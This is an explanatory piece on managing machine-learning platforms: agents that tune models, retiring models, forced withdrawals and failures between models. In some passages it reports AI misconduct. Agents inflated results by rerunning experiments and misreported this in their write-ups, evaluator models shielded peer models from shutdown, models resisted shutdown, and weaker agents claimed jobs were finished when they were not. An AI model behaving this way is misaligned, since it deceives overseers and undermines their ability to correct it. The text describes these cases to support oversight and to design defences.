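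That yardstick is a proxy metric. If engineers choose long watches, the agent will favour rewards that lead to long watches, whether or not users are later glad they watched. The live experiment is a better check, but only for effects that its metrics capture. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had the same weakness, since users' ratings were both a training reward and part of the test. A company that lets an agent edit the reward should at least prevent the agent from changing the metrics used to judge the result.

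In one case, the agent tuned four numbers in the reward with no offline score. The live experiment was the only check, so each setting the agent tried went to real users untested. Within two weeks it found a setting that improved both metrics, after engineers had tried and failed for several months.

Changing a model's reward also affects the rest of the platform. The new version's training loss cannot be compared with the old one's, so any monitor that tracks the loss needs a new baseline. The model register has to store the reward with each version. Otherwise, the platform may restore the old weights in a rollback and then retrain them towards the new objective.

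Agents seldom change a model's objective unless engineers steer them towards it. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of language model and agent software on improving six recommendation models, with 12 hours and one GPU for each attempt. The agents beat the original model in 35 of the 42 pairings. But 91.7% of their 4,425 experiments adjusted settings, changed the training procedure or averaged the predictions of several models, and only 1.0% changed the objective. Averaging was the most common approach, at 59%. The benchmark scored only prediction quality, but a business would also have to pay to run every model in the average.

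### Meta's agents and their checkpoints

In March 2026 Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank adverts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The agent's work ends with a proposal to launch a change. Because training takes hours or days, the agent shuts itself down after starting a job, and a background system wakes it when the job is done.

Before carrying out a plan, the agent estimates the GPU time it needs, and an engineer approves the budget. The agent then tests each idea separately, combines the promising ones, and spends the remaining budget on the best combinations. If a job runs out of memory or training becomes unstable, the agent consults a list of common failures and changes the plan within preset limits, without human help. It pauses or stops its runs when they reach the approved budget.

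Meta reports that the agent doubled average accuracy over the baseline across six models, without defining accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time can't become twice as accurate, so the claim may mean that the agent's changes improved accuracy twice as much as earlier methods did. Meta also reports that three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that would previously have taken 16 engineers, at two per model.

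A September paper on a closely related Meta system, *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), gives a more precise measure. It reports that the agent cut the prediction error of one experimental model by 2.56% in offline tests. Making the model larger had cut the error by 0.44%, and several rounds of architecture changes had cut it by 0.58%. The best result combined architecture changes with more efficient training. The paper also reports large rises in completed experiments per engineer and in the share of proposals that reviewers accept, but gives no figures for either.

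An engineer can approve, change or end the work at each boundary between stages. The engineer first accepts the agent's hypothesis or substitutes another, then confirms the planned experiments and their computing budget. After the runs, the engineer checks the results and statistics, and finally revises the proposal before it goes through the normal launch review. Gao and colleagues see the checkpoints as a way to limit the damage an error can do, since an engineer can catch invented code before the company pays for a training run. Each search requires four reviews, so if the retailer ran one search a month on each of its 40 models, its engineers would do 160 reviews a month.

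Gao and colleagues also tested how much the agent depends on knowledge of Meta's own systems. They asked single-step questions about one model's training settings, evaluation and infrastructure. A language model alone got 8% right, a general machine-learning agent with tools but no domain knowledge got 16%, and the full system got 68%. A company that installs a general-purpose agent should therefore expect poor results until it has documented how its own pipelines work. The full system still got about a third of the questions wrong, though it completed all four longer tasks in the next test, such as retraining a baseline on recent data.

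The paper lists five recurring failures:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented functions | The agent calls code that doesn't exist | Checks before training catch it, after it has used some computing |
| Baseline drift | Another team updates the incumbent, and the agent's gain disappears | Comparison with the current incumbent, which helps but doesn't solve the problem |
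| Fragile infrastructure | A brief outage looks like a failed idea, so the agent drops a good candidate | A retry procedure that tells the two apart |
| Overconfidence | The agent promotes a candidate after one lucky run | Automatic reruns when results vary too much |
| Faults of particular language models | Weaker models invent job numbers and pretend to have finished | None beyond the choice of a stronger model |

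The agent did best when it applied a technique that had worked on one model to a similar model. It keeps a file for each technique and each model, and engineers can review these files like any other code. The largest gains came from models that senior engineers had rarely had time to work on. A retailer with 40 models probably has many like this, and an improvement to its search ranking might also work for the model that picks products for the home page.

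### LinkedIn's success rates

LinkedIn has published more than the other two about how often its agents fail. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that the company can use separately or one after the other. AutoTorch writes models for PyTorch, the software framework LinkedIn is moving to, either from a specification or by converting an older model. AutoResearch looks for improvements to a model that already works.

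AutoTorch first writes the code and tests it on a sample of the data. Automatic checks confirm that the code works with LinkedIn's platform and that the loss falls during a trial of 30 training steps. For a conversion from TensorFlow, the older framework, another check compares the new model's predictions with those of the original. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, with a median of four rounds. The agent trains the model on the full data only after an engineer has reviewed the code.

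Of 115 runs, 92 completed both stages, and 77 of those (67% of all runs) produced a model that met the quality requirements. LinkedIn's teams estimate that moving a pipeline to the new framework now takes about two weeks instead of eight. This is elapsed time, so it doesn't measure how many hours of work the agents saved engineers.

AutoResearch works in rounds. It usually trains four variants of the incumbent model at once and waits for all of them to finish, so that it compares each with the same model. The best variant replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. When the time budget runs out, typically after two to three days, the system compares the final winner with the original model on held-out data. It doesn't use this result to choose again, which protects the result from the selection bias that comes with testing many candidates.

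The winning variant beat the original in 28 of 100 production pipelines. This count includes gains of any size, and a variant that is no better than the original will still beat it on fresh data about half the time, so a few of the 28 may be due to chance. Some of the improvements were very simple. In one classifier, the agent widened two layers from 24 and 12 units to 64 and 32, which raised the AUC on held-out data by 1.2%. An engineer could have tried that in an afternoon, but for many models nobody had the time.

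An engineer must approve deployment. The system does not handle live serving or live tests, and Ray and colleagues warn that a model with better offline scores may behave differently on production traffic.

### Records the agent cannot edit

A separate program, the orchestrator, keeps AutoResearch's history. It submits the training jobs, records the scores, and tracks the incumbent and the remaining time. It is separate partly because a search spans several agent sessions and LinkedIn's production work can reclaim the GPUs at any moment, so a new session needs a reliable account of what earlier ones tried. The orchestrator also ties each score to the code that produced it.

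The other reason is that agents misreport their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently reused older methods and achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

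Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented existing ideas as more or less new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such an agent reports, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

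An orchestrator makes that check much easier because it logs each training run it starts. A reviewer can see that the winning score came from the best of a dozen near-copies, even if the agent's report omits them.

Even with good records, a platform needs a sufficiently strict rule for replacing the current model. NetEase, a Chinese games company, learned this from the system that improves recommendations in its gaming-community app. In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) reconstructed 1,586 completed evaluations. Language models proposed the changes and wrote the code, while ordinary programs ran the training, read the metrics and decided what to keep. A change became part of the baseline for all later experiments if it scored above a fixed threshold in a single run, which happened about 70 times.

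Zhang and colleagues call the danger a "KEEP ratchet". Suppose the agent tries 800 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About 40 will enter the baseline, and the progress chart will climb 40 steps although the model is no better. Requiring each change that passes to pass again, with fresh data and a new random seed, would reduce the 40 to about two and add only 5% to the number of runs. NetEase's software could raise the threshold in line with the measured noise, but that option was switched off, and the company's records don't show how many of the 70 changes were real improvements.

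### Who makes each decision

The three systems divide the work between agents and people at different points:

| Decision | YouTube | Meta | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Agent, starting from an engineer's idea | Agent, and an engineer accepts or replaces the hypothesis | Agent, with directions from engineers if they have any |
| Train the candidate | Agent | Agent, within a budget that an engineer approves | Agent, though an engineer reviews newly generated models before full training |
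| Test it on live users | Agent | People, after reviewing the agent's proposal | People, outside the system |
| Launch it | After an engineer has reviewed the live metrics | People, through the normal launch review | An engineer approves |
| Remove it | Agent, for candidates in experiments | No role for the agent | No role for the agent |

YouTube's agents go furthest, because they decide which models real users see during an experiment. But they remove only candidates that lose in experiments, and withdrawing a model that other systems rely on is much harder.

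Other companies give their agents different amounts of control. *AgentX* (2026) describes a production system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, whose agents also run the live tests, with guardrails that can block a candidate. At NetEase, engineers choose which candidates go to a live test and approve every full rollout. Nine changes got that far, and eight of them raised the total time that users spent on content, by between 1.0% and 1.7%. *SR-Agent* (2026), a system for online shopping, lets its agents change only a limited layer of rules applied after the ranking. The agents therefore can't improve the architecture, but people can audit their changes and test them quickly.

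### How far the results carry over

Most of this evidence is about models that rank videos, posts, products or adverts, and comes from companies describing their own systems. Ranking suits these agents because large numbers of users respond within seconds, and a poor recommendation does little harm before the platform withdraws it.

Traffic on that scale made YouTube's small gains measurable. Suppose 3% of the retailer's visitors buy something, and an agent finds a ranking change that raises this share by a relative 0.06%, as much as YouTube gained from the new optimiser. By the sample-size formula for canary releases, the retailer would need 1.4 billion visitors in each group to detect the increase. To detect a gain of 1.1%, the largest in YouTube's table, it would need about 4.2 million in each.

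In *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents at the e-commerce company Alibaba revised an advert-ranking model over 50 rounds. A seven-day live test on a shopping platform in Southeast Asia then compared the revised model with the original, with 20% of users in each group. The revised model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the share of adverts that users clicked by 1.02%. A large shop can detect gains of this size, but a smaller one would have to rely on offline scores for most changes and couldn't be sure that the agents' changes were improving the business metric.

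Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle for the fraud model. With a six-week wait for disputes, the platform could complete at most eight consecutive rounds of live testing a year, while YouTube's online agent updates its ranking daily. Mistakes are also more harmful, because an experimental recipe that turns away honest customers harms each of them immediately.

Even an agent that can improve any metric it is given is of little help with some models, because the company doesn't yet know which metric to improve. A chat assistant should solve customers' problems, but the retailer can easily measure only whether they rate the chat well or stop asking. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the tests in which agents make progress are narrow, with success that is easy to verify.

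The evidence conflicts on whether agents mainly lack ideas or the skill to carry them out. Tian and colleagues gave one agent a library of techniques from research papers and competitions, and its scores were 14% higher on average than when it worked alone. Asking it to brainstorm and pick its own best ideas helped very little. They conclude that ideas are the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's test, though, newer models that had apparently memorised the human method still failed to match it. The tasks were very different, as Tian and colleagues supplied a working model and techniques already tried on similar models, whereas Epoch AI asked for a new way to train a language model.

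A business will usually be closer to the first situation if it has a working pipeline and a reliable offline test. The size of the gain still depends on how much the existing model can be improved. In the same benchmark, agents improved models of a newer type by 29% on average, but improved click-prediction models, which researchers have refined for years, by only 3%. On one model that handled search and recommendations together, five of the seven agents made the results worse.

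The retailer's demand forecast would be a sensible place to start. Actual sales come in every day, and the platform can replay last year's sales to score a new recipe without involving customers. Products that sold out are the main exception, because their sales figures understate how many people wanted them. An agent that trained on those figures would learn to order too little of the most popular products.

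## Retiring a model

Each time retraining or an agent produces a better demand-forecasting model, the retailer has to decide how long to keep the old one. The retailer may retire a model because it performs so badly that retraining no longer helps, because it costs more than it earns, or because a better one has replaced it. In these cases the retailer chooses the date. A court or government may also order the model out of service, or its supplier may withdraw it, and then they set the date, sometimes without notice.

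A platform can use its own records to find models to retire. If a model that suggests gift wrapping costs $900 a month to run and adds $600 a month to profits before that cost, the platform can propose withdrawing it. The platform needs a full year of data first, because such a model might earn nothing until November and then cover its annual running cost in six weeks.

### The steps and which ones can be undone

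The platform should take the irreversible step last. The table shows the steps for an old version of the fraud model.

| Step | What the platform does | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find dependent systems | Reads the register and the access logs to see what still calls the old version | Nothing has changed yet |
| Prove the replacement | Tests the new version on the work of each dependent system, not only the checkout | Yes, except for decisions made during live tests |
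| Drain traffic | Moves requests to the new version in stages until the old one receives none | Yes, within minutes, while the old version is still running |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the keys that let the old version read orders and payments | Yes, but someone must issue and install new keys |
| Archive | Stores the weights, code, settings and test results, and shuts down the servers | Yes, in hours or days, if the archived copy works |
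| Delete | Destroys every copy of the weights | No, and retraining would produce only a similar model |

The platform drains traffic from the old model before revoking its keys, so that if a forgotten system still calls that version, it gets an answer and the call appears in the logs. The platform should revoke the keys soon afterwards, because people pay little attention to a model without traffic, and an attacker who takes over its server could use the keys to read payment records.

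A retired model should be deleted only if there is a separate reason to delete it. A fraud model's files may take up less than a gigabyte, so storing them costs a few cents a month. One good reason for deletion is that the model learned from data the retailer has no right to keep. Otherwise the archive is worth having, and the law may require the retailer to keep some of the records in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers.

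### Undeclared users

Access logs show many of the systems that nobody entered in the register, but only if they go back far enough. A finance report that calls the fraud model once a quarter is missing from most 30-day logs. The logs must also distinguish between callers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can export their usage by API key, the password a program uses to call a model. If four of the retailer's systems share a key, the export shows them as one user, so each system should have its own key.

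Model names can also make it unclear what is being retired. Suppliers offer aliases, which are names that point to a particular dated version of a model. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer pointed out that a shutdown list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version behind it, so it was unclear whether that version would also be shut down. The register should record both the name a system calls and the dated version that name points to.

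Other systems that depend on a model run on another company's software. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the office automation service Make, warned customers that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. The retailer's marketing team could have built such an automation without telling any engineer.

A short planned interruption can find users that the logs missed. The platform turns the old version off for ten minutes on a quiet morning, with an engineer ready to restore it, and watches for errors across the company. It should also watch business figures, because some systems fail without reporting an error. For example, a refund model that treats a missing fraud score as zero will keep approving refunds. The interruption also can't reveal a quarterly job that isn't running at the time, which is one reason to keep the old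 version working for a full quarter after draining it.

The owners of systems that depend on a model need a warning and the name of a replacement before any interruption. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that research on software interfaces recommends marking a function as deprecated before removing it. The cloud company DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it retires a model. Seven days after the email, it hides the model from its control panel, but programs can still call it. This discourages new users while existing ones finish moving.

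### Customers for whom the old version was better

A replacement model can make fewer errors overall but more errors for some users. Suppose the chat assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, 500 of them in Dutch. The new version cuts wrong answers from 800 a day to 600, but wrong answers in Dutch rise from 50 to 100. A platform that compares only the totals will retire the old version and double the error rate for customers who write in Dutch.

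The usual test set is too small to show a rise in the error rate on Dutch questions from 10% to 20%. About 25 of its 500 questions are in Dutch, and one version would get two or three of them wrong while the other would get five wrong. By the sample-size formula for canary releases, detecting the rise takes about 200 Dutch questions for each version. The retailer can collect that many within a day.

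If the test confirms the problem, the retailer can keep the old version for Dutch questions while it works on the new one. It then has to maintain two prompts and two sets of tests, and it can do this only while the supplier still offers the old model.

### What a fallback is worth

Keeping an old version ready as a fallback costs money every month, and the retailer may never need it. Suppose a ready copy of the old fraud model costs $400 a month, there is a 1% chance each month of needing it, and its absence would cost $60,000. The expected loss without it is

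0.01 × $60,000 = $600 a month

so the copy is worth keeping, with an expected saving of $200 a month. It stops being worthwhile when the monthly chance falls below 400 / 60,000, or 0.67%, which is about once in 12 and a half years. The chance is usually highest just after a replacement, before the slow metrics have arrived, so the platform should repeat the calculation every month.

The calculation assumes that the old version will work when the retailer needs it. If it works only 60% of the time, it saves $360 a month but costs $400. The old version may well fail if nobody has tried it since the checkout changed its data format. The platform can check by sending it a few recorded orders each week.

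Archiving a copy of a retired model may be better than keeping one running. For example, if a business loses $12,000 for each day it has no fraud model, five days without one would lose it $60,000. If engineers can restore the archived copy in one day, the loss would be only $12,000.

| Option | Monthly cost | Expected monthly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Archived copy | $10 | $120 | $130 |
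| Running copy | $400 | $0 | $400 |

The running copy is the cheapest option only if the first day alone would cost more than $39,000. That might be true in the week before Christmas, so the retailer could run the copy in December and archive it in January.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

These sums leave out what a model is worth to its users, which its owner may not know. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Users protested within hours. OpenAI reversed its decision within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

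*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the model's withdrawal. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai concludes that forcing the change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The study measured only which words appeared together, so it can't establish the cause.

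Wu's study covers a longer period and includes 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that it had no equivalent. Only 2% of all posts with clear content were mainly about alternatives. Wu interprets this as doubt that any replacement would be good enough, rather than a request for help switching models.

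Neither study shows how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Both collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which people who wanted the model retired had little reason to use, and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, for classification.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. By then it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the percentage doesn't show how much each of them relied on it. Users protested again despite the notice and the better replacement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Wu counted more posts around this withdrawal than around the first, though by then the movement was already organised.

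Users' attachment to a model can also be a reason to retire it. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A person needs to make this decision because usage data can't show whether a preference for a model is healthy or harmful.

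The retailer's customers are unlikely to grieve for its chat assistant, but its staff may have built their working day around it. Before retiring a model, the platform can list the heaviest users so that someone can ask them what they would lose. The platform can also let them use both the old and new versions for a while. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an option like this for business customers, who can turn on selected older models for a limited period.

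### When the supplier sets the date

The chat assistant runs on a vendor's model, so the retailer will eventually have to replace that model when the vendor retires it. Requests to the old model fail after the retirement date. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were available for about 13 and 14 months, which suggests that the retailer should plan for a forced change roughly once a year.

| Supplier and type of model | Minimum notice |
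|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

Sixty days' notice is enough for the retailer if it starts at once. It needs two weeks to choose a replacement and test it offline, a week for shadow running, and 25 days for a comparison on 10% of traffic, a total of 46 days. Two weeks' notice would leave time for little more than the offline tests, so a preview model is a poor choice for an important job.

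These minimums are not a safe basis for planning. OpenAI may retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but its schedule shows only three for GPT-4o, which it will remove from the developer service on 14 January 2027. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page gave six months as the usual minimum, three times as long as today. The retailer may also buy the model through Amazon or Google, which set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so the platform can check them every day and start looking for a replacement when a date appears.

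A model is harder to replace if the retailer has fine-tuned it on a vendor's service. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers can't start new training jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform. A retailer that kept all its training data would still have to take it to another supplier to train a replacement.

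### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (11:21 p.m. in central Europe), the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

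The government was concerned about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic complied with the order but called the finding narrow, and later reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

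When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A platform should therefore treat a restored model as a new version and test it again before returning traffic to it.

Businesses cannot easily predict the next order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A platform that switches to the newest model on the day of release takes on more of this risk. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so a retailer that had stayed on Opus 4.8 that week would have noticed no change.

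In its advice to companies after the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends checking aliases, routing rules and fallbacks for hidden links to a suspended model. The law firm also warns that a substitute may need its own review, since customer contracts or data rules may not allow it. A company can't do that work in the hours an order leaves, so the platform should have the following ready:

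- a list of every system that reaches the model, under any name and through any other company's software
- a replacement that has passed the retailer's tests with a prompt written for it and that meets the same limits on speed, language and the location of data
- a second replacement from another supplier, in case the first supplier loses all its models
- permission, agreed in advance, to switch at night without waking anyone
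- a basic service for the case in which no model is available, such as an order-status page and a contact form
- the retailer's own copies of its prompts and test questions, because suppliers retire those tools too (OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and its evaluation service)
- a log of when access stopped and which model took over

The retailer can test the arrangement by running the chat assistant on its replacement for an hour every quarter. If customers get worse answers during that hour, the retailer finds out while it can still switch back.

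### Evaluators that know what a low score means

When a platform retires a model for poor results, the evidence often comes from another AI model that scores the old one's answers. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, evaluator models often failed to assess a peer faithfully when a low score would lead to the peer's shutdown.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers don't know why the models protect each other. The researchers suggest that the models may be playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying too broadly what they learned about avoiding harm. They don't rule out a real motive to preserve other models. Role-play is plausible because the tests took place at a fictional AI company, which may resemble a story about AI. If the models were playing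 a role, the problem could be rarer in a shop's routine quality checks.

Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind studied why models resist their own shutdown and traced most of that behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such wording the behaviour almost disappeared, and companies' real prompts rarely contained it. This finding may not apply to evaluators, because Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, said that its prompts had no such emphasis. Still, it shows that such results can depend heavily on wording, so a retailer should test its evaluator with the prompts it actually uses.

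A platform's operators can guard against distorted scores without knowing what distorts them. They should give the evaluator only the customer's question, the answer and the marking rules, without telling it what a low score will lead to. The evaluator should return only a score. A separate program then compares the average score with the retirement threshold. The evaluator has no access to that program or to the model's files.

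An evaluating model should not be able to identify the model it is judging. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, proposes removing model names, suppliers and version numbers from everything the evaluator reads. The software restores them after recording the decision, so auditors can see which model received which score. Hiding these details may also reduce the favouritism that AI judges show towards their own model families. Dietrich expects writing style to reveal little about a model's identity when its answers are short and its role is fixed, but has not tested the design. One suggested check is to ask a language model to guess which model wrote each answer. If it guesses better than chance, the answers still contain clues to their source.

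The retailer can test whether the prospect of retiring the model affects the evaluator's scores by having it score the same 300 answers twice, once with a note that the model will be retired if its average score is low and once without the note. If the scores are higher with the note, the evaluator is unsuitable for the job. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the evaluator is suitable, since it may react to cues that the test left out.

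A script or a staff member should score the answers independently of the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator passes 279 of 300 answers about refunds, but a script that compares each quoted amount with the order system finds only 258 correct. The evaluator has then passed at least 21 wrong answers, and its 93% pass rate is not a good reason to keep the old assistant in service. Where no script can check the answers, staff can mark a random sample without seeing the evaluator's scores.

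## Failures that arise between models

Suppose each of the retailer's 40 models has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the retailer should expect at least one failure in about one month out of three. Most of those months would be easy to handle, because three or more models would fail in the same month only about once in 11 years.

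Models that share a dependency don't fail independently. If 12 of the 40 run on one vendor's service, and that service fails in one month out of a hundred, all 12 fail together about once every eight years. Each model can still have a 99% record, and the average is still 0.4 failures a month, but many of the failures happen at the same time. The 99% figure also leaves out faults that appear only when two models interact, because it describes each model on its own.

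### An improvement that breaks the next model

A retailer's demand forecast feeds another model, which decides how much stock to order. Suppose the forecast has been 20% too low for years. It predicts sales of 800 units for a product that will sell 1,000. The ordering model has learned from past sales to add 25%, so it orders 1,000. The data team then releases a new forecast that correctly predicts 1,000. It passes every release gate because its error has fallen from 20% to zero. The ordering model still adds 25%, so the retailer buys 1,250 units, 250 more than it can sell.

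Google engineers described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), under the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model has adapted to a badly calibrated input and gets worse when somebody corrects that input without telling anyone. They also warn against stacking small correction models on top of one another, because improving any one model can then make the whole system worse and leave the team unable to improve anything. They drew on experience with live systems and did not measure how often this happens.

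Retraining the ordering model would fix the retailer's problem, but retraining doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested retraining on a system that finds cars and pedestrians in pairs of camera images. One model measures the shift between the two images, which gives the distance to each object, and detectors use the result to find the cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21, but after the researchers retrained the detectors on its output, one car detector's average precision (a score out of 100) had fallen from 39.9 to 38.8, and one pedestrian detector's from 34.4 to 27.6.

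The new version was more accurate close to the camera and less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distances had improved. But the detector also trained on distant people, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby people, the new distance model gave better results than the old one. A second pedestrian detector scored about the same with either version on the same measure, so the damage also depends on which model receives the output.

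Errors in two models can also cancel out. The warehouse might plan its shifts by adding a forecast of web orders to a forecast of phone orders. If the web forecast is 500 too high and the phone forecast is 500 too low, the total is right, but correcting only one of them makes the total wrong by 500.

### Controllers that react to each other

Models can affect each other without exchanging any data. Sculley and colleagues point out that if one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, each changes the clicks the other learns from. Feedback through training data is slow. It is faster when two controllers, programs that adjust a setting to keep a number on target, respond to the same number.

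Say the retailer's staff can review 500 held orders a day. One controller adjusts the fraud model's threshold to keep the queue at 500. Another team has built a controller that decides how many held orders from regular customers to release without review, and it has the same target. Each corrects 120% of any gap it sees, a slight overreaction that does little harm when it acts alone. When both act, the gap changes as follows:

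gap tomorrow = (1 − a − b) × gap today

Here a and b are the shares of the gap that the two controllers correct. With one controller, each day's gap is −0.2 times the previous day's, so it soon disappears. With both, the multiplier is −1.4, so the gap grows.

| Day | Queue with one controller | Queue with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 480 | 360 |
| 2 | 504 | 696 |
| 3 | 499 | 226 |
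| 4 | 500 | 884 |

The swings die out only if a + b is less than 2. Either team could test its own controller for a year without seeing the problem.

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a similar case in cloud computing. A customer's software moves traffic away from the busier of two servers, while the cloud provider's software speeds up the busier one. Both act once a minute, so they overcorrect together until all the traffic swings from one server to the other and half the capacity is idle. Ford admitted that the example was contrived, but similar failures do occur. *Kivi* (2023), which checks the software that assigns programs to servers, lists a case in which the settings for placing programs conflicted with those for removing duplicates, and the system oscillated.

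Mobile network engineers, who run several independent controllers on the same radio equipment, divide such conflicts into three types. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) defines them, and all three could occur at the retailer:

- In a direct conflict, two controllers set the same parameter, such as the fraud threshold. The permissions in the model register can prevent this.
- In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same metric, as with the review queue.
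- In an implicit conflict, nobody has recorded a link between the parameter and the metric. For example, a pricing model might discount gift cards and so change the mix of orders the fraud model sees.

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) estimates the damage before deployment, using statistics collected separately for each controller. Operators can use the estimate to choose how often each controller should act. In the review queue, if the second controller acted only every fourth day, the first would have three days to shrink the gap to under 1% of its original size, and the oscillation would stop.

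### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automated processes can also fail because of the order in which they finish. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one such failure, which disrupted services in the cloud provider's Northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that turns a name into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for which addresses the name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. They worked independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

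Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place. On the night of the outage, the sequence was as follows:

1. One Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
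4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan that was now in use.

The deletion removed every address for the service in that region. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records after a little over two and a half hours.

By then the fault had spread to the system that manages Amazon's rental servers, which depended on DynamoDB. When the database came back, that system had so much queued work that tasks timed out before it could finish them. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Later, the service that spreads traffic across servers began checking new servers before their network connections were ready. Healthy servers alternately failed and passed these checks, so the service kept removing and restoring them.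 The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which caused automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic failover.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a failover can remove, a new test of the recovery process for the servers it rents out, and a way to slow incoming work when a queue gets long.

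This failure did not require AI, but a managing platform could repeat it with models instead of addresses. Suppose one release job for the fraud model is delayed after its version check, while another puts version 3.4 live and deletes everything older than 3.2. If the delayed job then switches the checkout to version 3.1, the checkout will call a model that no longer exists. The platform should repeat the version check as part of the switch operation and refuse to delete any live version.

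### Many jobs on one supplier

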